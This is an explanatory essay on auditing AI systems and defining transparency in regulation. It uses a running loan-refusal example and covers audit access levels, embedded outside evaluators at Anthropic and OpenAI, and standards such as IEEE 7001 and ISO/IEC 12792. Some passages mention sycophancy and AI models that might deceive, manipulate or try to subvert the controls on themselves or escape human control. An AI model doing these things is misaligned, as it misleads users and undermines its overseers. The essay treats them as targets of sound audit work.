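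Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and knows a limit on how fast the output can change. For a single input, their formula implies that five queries would detect such an effect about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten inputs that can all change at once, they estimate the auditor would need roughly 20,000 queries. Software can easily run that many, but the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

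These results hold even when everyone is honest. A lender may also choose the explanation that suits it best, and a company can make its explanations look acceptable while its model discriminates. An auditor therefore has good reason to test the decisions themselves.

### Is querying the model enough?

For some claims, such as whether Ana's address changed her result, querying is plainly enough. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, are more concerned with large, general-purpose systems, and distinguish four forms of access:

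- *Black-box access* lets auditors submit inputs and see outputs.
- *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words.
- *White-box access* lets auditors examine all the model's parameters and calculations, and train it further.
- *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the company developed and uses the system, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

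The main objection to relying on black-box access is that a system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss rare failures. A query can prove that a fault exists, but no finite number of queries can prove that there are none unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Queries also test the system as a whole, so they may not show whether the model itself refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked the answer.

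Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. An auditor who worries that a model adapts its answers to users' politics can look for examples in many conversations. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether the model's internal calculations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, this is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers in this way than any set of conversations without examples. White-box auditors can also retrain a model slightly to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

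Outside-the-box information can help an auditor find the cause of a problem. Queries would show that a long credit history hurts applicants in Ana's district, but not why. The training data might show that borrowers there with long histories really did repay less often, or that someone had mislabelled the old loans, and these causes would need very different remedies.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system being audited, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box queries are useful but not sufficient. The paper also claims that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if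 the company gives the auditor the same system that its customers use.

Companies object that deeper access could leak their trade secrets or a model that criminals could misuse. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the parameters, or work in a secure room at the company. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities, and to the confidentiality duties of financial auditors. They also suspect that companies want to avoid the bad publicity or lawsuits that could follow if an audit revealed poor performance or careless risk management.

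Google made a different objection while lobbying the EU about the AI Act in 2021. It argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little of what a trained model has learned, but the argument doesn't apply to the model's parameters, its training data or the company's own test results.

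### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside audits of the most advanced models had relied on black-box access. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, describes an early pilot in which companies gave much more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR access their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

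Auditors with more access weren't always free to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this condition, but readers couldn't know what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company compares them to the inspectors regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators are supposed to examine that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information.

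OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assignments are narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

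Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners. A narrow assignment can still produce good evidence on its own subject, provided readers know what the assessors could not examine. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

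Assessors working inside a company can examine more than a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught problems such as a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model, and assessors can't learn this by querying the model.

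Two reports on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November show the value and limits of this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the company's public document with a private version and other confidential data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public document would have had much less basis for that doubt.

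The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic was therefore much more transparent to METR than to the public, who have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see.

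Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic doubt about auditing this kind of risk, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. An auditor of Ana's lender can at least calculate an approval rate and compare it with a benchmark. Anthropic's early warning threshold is a step towards claims that can be checked, because it was specific enough for METR to question whether the company's models had already crossed it.

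## Why the wording stays loose, and whether tighter definitions would help

An inspector who must decide whether a credit-scoring system is "sufficiently transparent" under the AI Act has no criterion as definite as Anthropic's early warning threshold. Most other governance texts are no more exact. Researchers who have compared these texts largely agree that the wording is loose, but there is less evidence about why it is loose or whether stricter definitions would help people like Ana.

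### How far the texts differ

In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents published between 2019 and 2024: the AI Act, the ethics guidelines of an expert group that advised the European Commission, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, ISO/IEC 22989, two German guides to trustworthy AI, and IEEE 7000, an engineering association's standard on ethical system design. They wrote 24 questions, such as whether a document connects transparency with explaining particular outputs. At least two team members answered every question about each document with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and a group of at least five settled disagreements.

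| What the document does | Documents out of seven |
|---|---|
| Treats transparency as depending on the audience | 7 |
| Connects transparency with explaining particular outputs | 6 |
| Names affected people who don't use the system as an audience | 6 |
| Requires or proposes telling users that a system uses AI | 5 |
| Clearly defines transparency or a closely related term | 4 |
| Names testing or auditing organisations as an audience | 4 |
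| Clearly names regulators or public authorities as an audience | 2 |
| Explicitly covers models that one company builds and another adapts | 1 |

Genovesi and colleagues concluded that no two documents had completely compatible conceptions of transparency. Complete compatibility is a demanding test, because two documents can differ on one of 24 questions and agree on everything that matters to Ana. Many of the differences are omissions, so a company could satisfy several documents by following the longest list. NIST and the Council of Europe create a worse problem by giving "interpretability" opposite meanings, and comparing which topics each document covers wouldn't reveal it.

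The figures on audiences are more informative. All seven documents treat transparency as depending on who receives the information, but only two clearly provide for regulators. Genovesi and colleagues call their work a pilot study. They chose documents important in Europe, and many of the ratings required judgement.

Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, compared policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK with research on explanation. They found that the policies often relied on coarse notions of explanation. For example, "end-users" could mean the people who use a system, such as the loan officer at Ana's lender, or the people who receive an explanation, such as Ana. Some of the findings are now out of date because Nannini and colleagues worked partly from drafts, including a version of the AI Act without a right to an explanation.

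*The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) compared ethics guidelines, laws and standards. The guidelines set out principles without concrete measures. The law left technical detail to standards, and most of the relevant standards were still drafts. A developer could therefore read all three kinds of text without finding an exact requirement.

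The problem predates these comparisons. The count of 84 ethics guidelines comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who found transparency in 73 of them. They included "explainability", "explicability" and "understandability" under that heading, so the figure measures how common a group of words is. According to Schneeberger and colleagues, the guidelines differed on what organisations should disclose, with suggestions ranging from source code to investments. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes that the sample included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

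### Where the looseness comes from

Different disciplines use the same words differently. In April 2021, Graziani and colleagues held a workshop with 18 invited experts as part of a project covering eight fields, from law and sociology to machine learning. They found that EU legislation uses "transparent" to refer to meaningful information about a system's logic, while developers use it to mean that they can follow the mechanism. Asked about a transparent car, developers would think of the pistons, while legislators would think of what a driver needs to know to start, steer and stop.

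This was a small, selected group, and disciplines can't be the whole cause, because computer scientists such as Miller and Rudin also disagree with each other. Still, a habit in one field can narrow a word's meaning for everyone. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that people in AI ethics often use "transparency" to mean only the workings of the machine. This usage leaves out the human decisions around the machine, such as the lender's choice of a pass mark.

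Gyevnar and colleagues argue that law can't simply adopt technical terms. Scientists use "causation" to describe events, but a court also has to decide which causes make someone responsible, so not every scientific cause is a legal one. Similarly, a court would ask whether an explanation lets Ana contest her refusal, which a technical definition may not cover. This argument comes from legal theory, but it gives a good reason to expect that courts and developers would end up using a term differently again even if they started with the same definition.

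The word "transparency" also has to serve several audiences. Bell and colleagues conclude that no single design for transparency suits everyone, and that even people in the same group may disagree about what is meaningful. The questionnaire in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* lets people choose between options such as the system's instructions, its training data, independent audits and a way to report a harmful answer, or say that they prefer just the answer. Because needs vary this much, a short definition of transparency is likely to be either vague or incomplete, but that doesn't explain why a law would leave out which audience a particular duty is for.

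Negotiation is another likely cause, but the evidence for it is incomplete. During work on the AI Act, the Council, which represents member governments, proposed replacing "interpret" with "understand", which Schneeberger and colleagues consider equally vague. Parliament proposed defining transparency as using all technical means available under the state of the art to make a system's output interpretable. This would have been more demanding, though much of the difficulty would then have been in deciding what "interpretable" meant. The final Act doesn't contain the definition. The drafts show that negotiators dropped more specific wording, but not why. They may have done so to reach a compromise, or because they thought the wording was unworkable.

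There is better evidence that legislators leave wording open on purpose so that a law can outlast the technology. Schneeberger and colleagues explain that legislators write abstract rules because they can't amend a law for every technical development, and Genovesi and colleagues note that the AI Act explicitly leaves concrete technical measures to standards. Texts on AI do age quickly, and most of the documents that Genovesi and colleagues examined date from before large language models had much effect on the market. This is a good reason to avoid naming particular methods, but a law can still specify who should receive an explanation and when. For example, a law that doesn't mention Shapley values can still require a lender to explain a refusal to the applicant.

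Translation is a smaller cause of the loose wording. The CJEU found real differences in how the language versions of the GDPR express "meaningful", but NIST writes in English and still uses "interpretability" in two senses in one chapter.

Companies have a documented interest in secrecy. Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy in court, and Google lobbied against access to source code. Whether that interest made the definitions loose is conjecture. Nannini and colleagues suggest that companies may feel less threatened if they don't have to give users explanations that could become evidence against them. Schneeberger and colleagues warn that large companies could influence the definitions in standards, because standardisation is open to lobbying. Neither group documents a company asking for a vaguer definition. Companies also have a reason to want clear definitions, because a provider bears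 the risk of misreading the AI Act.

Finally, nobody has an agreed measure of whether an explanation has made someone understand. Nannini and colleagues report that researchers still lack suitable benchmarks for explanations, and Gyevnar and colleagues add that designing measures of legal compliance is a new challenge. Without an agreed measure, a numerical threshold for "sufficiently transparent" is hard to justify. That may be why drafters didn't set one, though this is an inference. Rules can still require explanations to be true, because a lender can test that without measuring anyone's understanding.

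The best-supported causes therefore explain why laws don't prescribe methods or set thresholds, but they are a much weaker justification for failing to specify what must be disclosed or explained, to whom and when.

### Open or exact wording?

The GDPR provides a good argument for open wording. If its drafters had listed what "meaningful information about the logic involved" must contain, they might well have included only the types of data and their general weights. The open phrase allowed the CJEU to require a faithful explanation of the individual result. But the ruling came almost seven years after the GDPR began to apply. Few people would spend years in court over a phone contract, as CK did, so an open clause may protect very little until somebody unusually persistent gets a court to interpret it.

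Exact wording can also encourage companies to do the minimum, as when American lenders pick the closest reason from a sample list. But vague wording allows this too. Nannini and colleagues expect uninterested providers to choose the easiest solution, and warn that companies could use explanations to draw attention to whatever looks good about a system. If the rule is exact, an inspector can at least point to what is missing.

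Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act is already a fairly exact rule of this kind. It requires online platforms to give people who see an advert meaningful information about the main parameters used to decide who sees it and, where applicable, how to change those parameters. The article works without defining transparency because it specifies who must get the information and what they must be able to find out. The meaning of "main" is still open to argument, as it is in the AI Act's right to an explanation.

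A precise requirement can also be wrong. Gyevnar and colleagues fear that legislators who overestimate explanation methods will write detailed requirements that nobody can meet. Even a careful definition may become loose in difficult cases. Graziani and colleagues propose calling an AI system interpretable if someone can translate its workings and outcomes into human-understandable language without affecting the system's validity. The lending model easily meets this definition. No short translation of the payment-fraud model would preserve everything it does, and for such cases Graziani and colleagues allow approximations that preserve validity as far as possible. This leaves open how close an approximation has to be, which a bank or an inspector would most need to know.

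Schneeberger and colleagues suggest that experts vote on definitions. Organisers would collect the main ones from influential papers, then ask the papers' authors and people attending major conferences to rate them for precision, clarity and comprehensiveness. They would report the combined ratings and repeat the process until opinions moved closer together. This could help researchers understand each other, and would give them more influence on standards bodies, where few of them take part. But the voters would all be specialists, and a popular definition of "explainability" wouldn't settle what a lender has to tell an applicant it refuses.

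Writing exact duties would probably help more than agreeing on exact definitions. Nannini and colleagues want policy documents that are flexible enough to adapt and specific enough to enforce. A single sentence can hardly be both, but a law could set a duty's purpose and audience and leave the contents and tests to a document that is easier to revise.

### Levels, lists and types

IEEE 7001 is an attempt to make transparency testable. It was a draft when Winfield, Booth and colleagues described it in *IEEE P7001* (2021), and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that IEEE has since ratified it. Winfield and colleagues doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, so they define transparency for the purposes of the standard, as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant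 to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. They define explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

The standard has a separate scale for each of five audiences, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). Winfield and colleagues describe what each audience needs:

| Audience | A basic form of transparency | A more demanding form |
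|---|---|---|
| End users | A care robot can answer "Why did you do that?" | It can also answer "What would you do if I fell down?" |
| The public and bystanders | The system identifies itself as a machine | It also warns people about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Documents on how the designer tested the system | Source code and whatever else is needed to repeat the tests |
| Accident investigators | A record of events before and during the accident | A record of the system's internal decisions as well |
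| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Information that the other groups receive | Evidence that the company assessed ethical risks |

Each level from 1 to 5 requires a property, and an assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has it. A buyer could use the scales to specify a system before anyone builds it, for example by demanding level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators. Level 1 is roughly what people could expect from a well-designed system in 2021, and some higher levels depended on unfinished research. The scales are a sensible way to be exact without requiring a particular method. The letter about Ana's supposed dependence on credit would fail the assessment because it isn't honest.

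The standard is meant to cover loan recommendation systems, but Ana doesn't clearly belong to any of the five groups. The loan officer is the user. If an assessor treated Ana as a member of the public, the lender could score well by telling her that it uses a machine and what data it collects. The pass-or-fail test also checks whether an explanation is available, which is easier than checking whether anyone has understood it.

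ISO and IEC took a different approach in ISO/IEC 12792, which they published in November 2025. One of its aims is "establishing a consistent terminology around transparency of AI systems". ISO/IEC sorts information into four levels:

- *context*, such as labour practices and environmental effects;
- *system*, such as intended and precluded uses;
- *model*, such as the features it extracts from its inputs and the procedure for building it;
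- *dataset*, such as where the data came from and their known biases.

According to a 2024 ISO/IEC draft, datasets have their own level partly because developers can reuse them in several systems. With this list, a bank could replace "the system must be transparent" in a contract with the specific items it wants. The standard is meant to help organisations identify what people need, so someone still has to decide which items a lender must provide, and to whom. The standard's table of contents has no heading about the reasons for a single decision.

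ISO/IEC 12792 is also a European standard, but that alone doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The common terminology isn't free either, since the standard costs 181 Swiss francs on ISO's website. Schneeberger and colleagues point out that such charges are a barrier for small developers. The charges would also be a barrier for an applicant who wanted to know what her lender's documents mean.

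The UK's guidance is free and starts from the person who receives the explanation. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* gives organisations practical advice on explaining decisions to the people they affect. ICO distinguishes six types of explanation:

| Type | What the lender could tell Ana |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Her long credit history lowered her score because she lives in the district |
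| Responsibility | Who can review the refusal, and how to ask for a review |
| Data | Which facts about her it used, and where it got them |
| Fairness | Whether it treats similar applicants in the same way |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable its scores are |
| Impact | How it considered what a refusal could do to an applicant |

These types separate needs that a general request for "an explanation" would combine. If the lender has Ana's old address, the data explanation would help her more than the rationale. The guidance also divides the types into process-based explanations, which cover how the organisation designed and governs the system, and outcome-based ones, which cover a particular decision. This division is similar to the one between global and local, but not the same. A description of who chose the training data is process-based, but it doesn't explain how the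 model treats applicants in general.

Organisations can choose which types of explanation a person needs, so Ana's lender might decide that she doesn't need the rationale. They also have some freedom to ignore the advice, because the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining AI in practice* describes itself as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO put it under review after a new data law in June 2025.

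### One clause rewritten

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A version for credit scoring might read:

> Before a refusal takes effect, the system must show the reviewing officer the applicant's score, the pass mark, the data used, and every input that would reverse the refusal if it alone were different. If no single input would do so, the system must show the smallest combinations that would. The provider must demonstrate that this information is correct and complete, and that officers who have it find more planted errors in test applications than officers who have only the score and the data.

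| | Article 13 | The rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A system's output | A refusal, including the pass mark |
| Scope | Not stated | One application (local) |
| Audience | Deployers | The officer who reviews the refusal |
| Moment | Not stated for individual outputs | Before the refusal takes effect |
| Test of adequacy | "Sufficiently" and "appropriately" | The changes are correct and complete, and officers find more errors |

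In Ana's case, the officer would see that changing either her short credit history or her address outside the district would have reversed the refusal. The system couldn't show one and leave out the other, as the lender could in a letter. The officer would also have a good reason to check whether her address was current. Extra information distracted participants from mistakes in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, and the second half of the test would make the provider prove that it doesn't do the same to officers.

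The clause still leaves a good deal to judgement. Ana's three facts are yes-or-no, but a high enough income might reverse almost any refusal, so someone has to decide how large a change is worth showing. Larger models also make the search harder, and a provider might reasonably ask how much of it is enough. If the payment-fraud model's 87 inputs were all yes-or-no, checking each change on its own would take 87 queries, but checking every combination of three would take 105,995.

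Someone also has to choose which errors to plant and how many officers to test. Suppose officers with the extra information found 40 of 100 planted errors, and officers without it found 30 of another 100. If each error were an independent trial and the information made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 14% of the time. A regulator would have to decide whether to accept this result or demand a larger trial.

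The clause would not give Ana an explanation, which would require a separate clause with her as the audience. The officer would know that her district mattered, but the clause would not settle whether the lender may use it at all.

Recruitment, exam marking and other high-risk uses would need different versions of the tests, and putting all of them into the Act would make it long and hard to update. The Commission could instead include them in its forthcoming guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and leave Article 13 as it is. The guidelines wouldn't bind a court, but providers could read them for free, and the Commission could revise them if the tests turned out to be too easy or impossible to pass.
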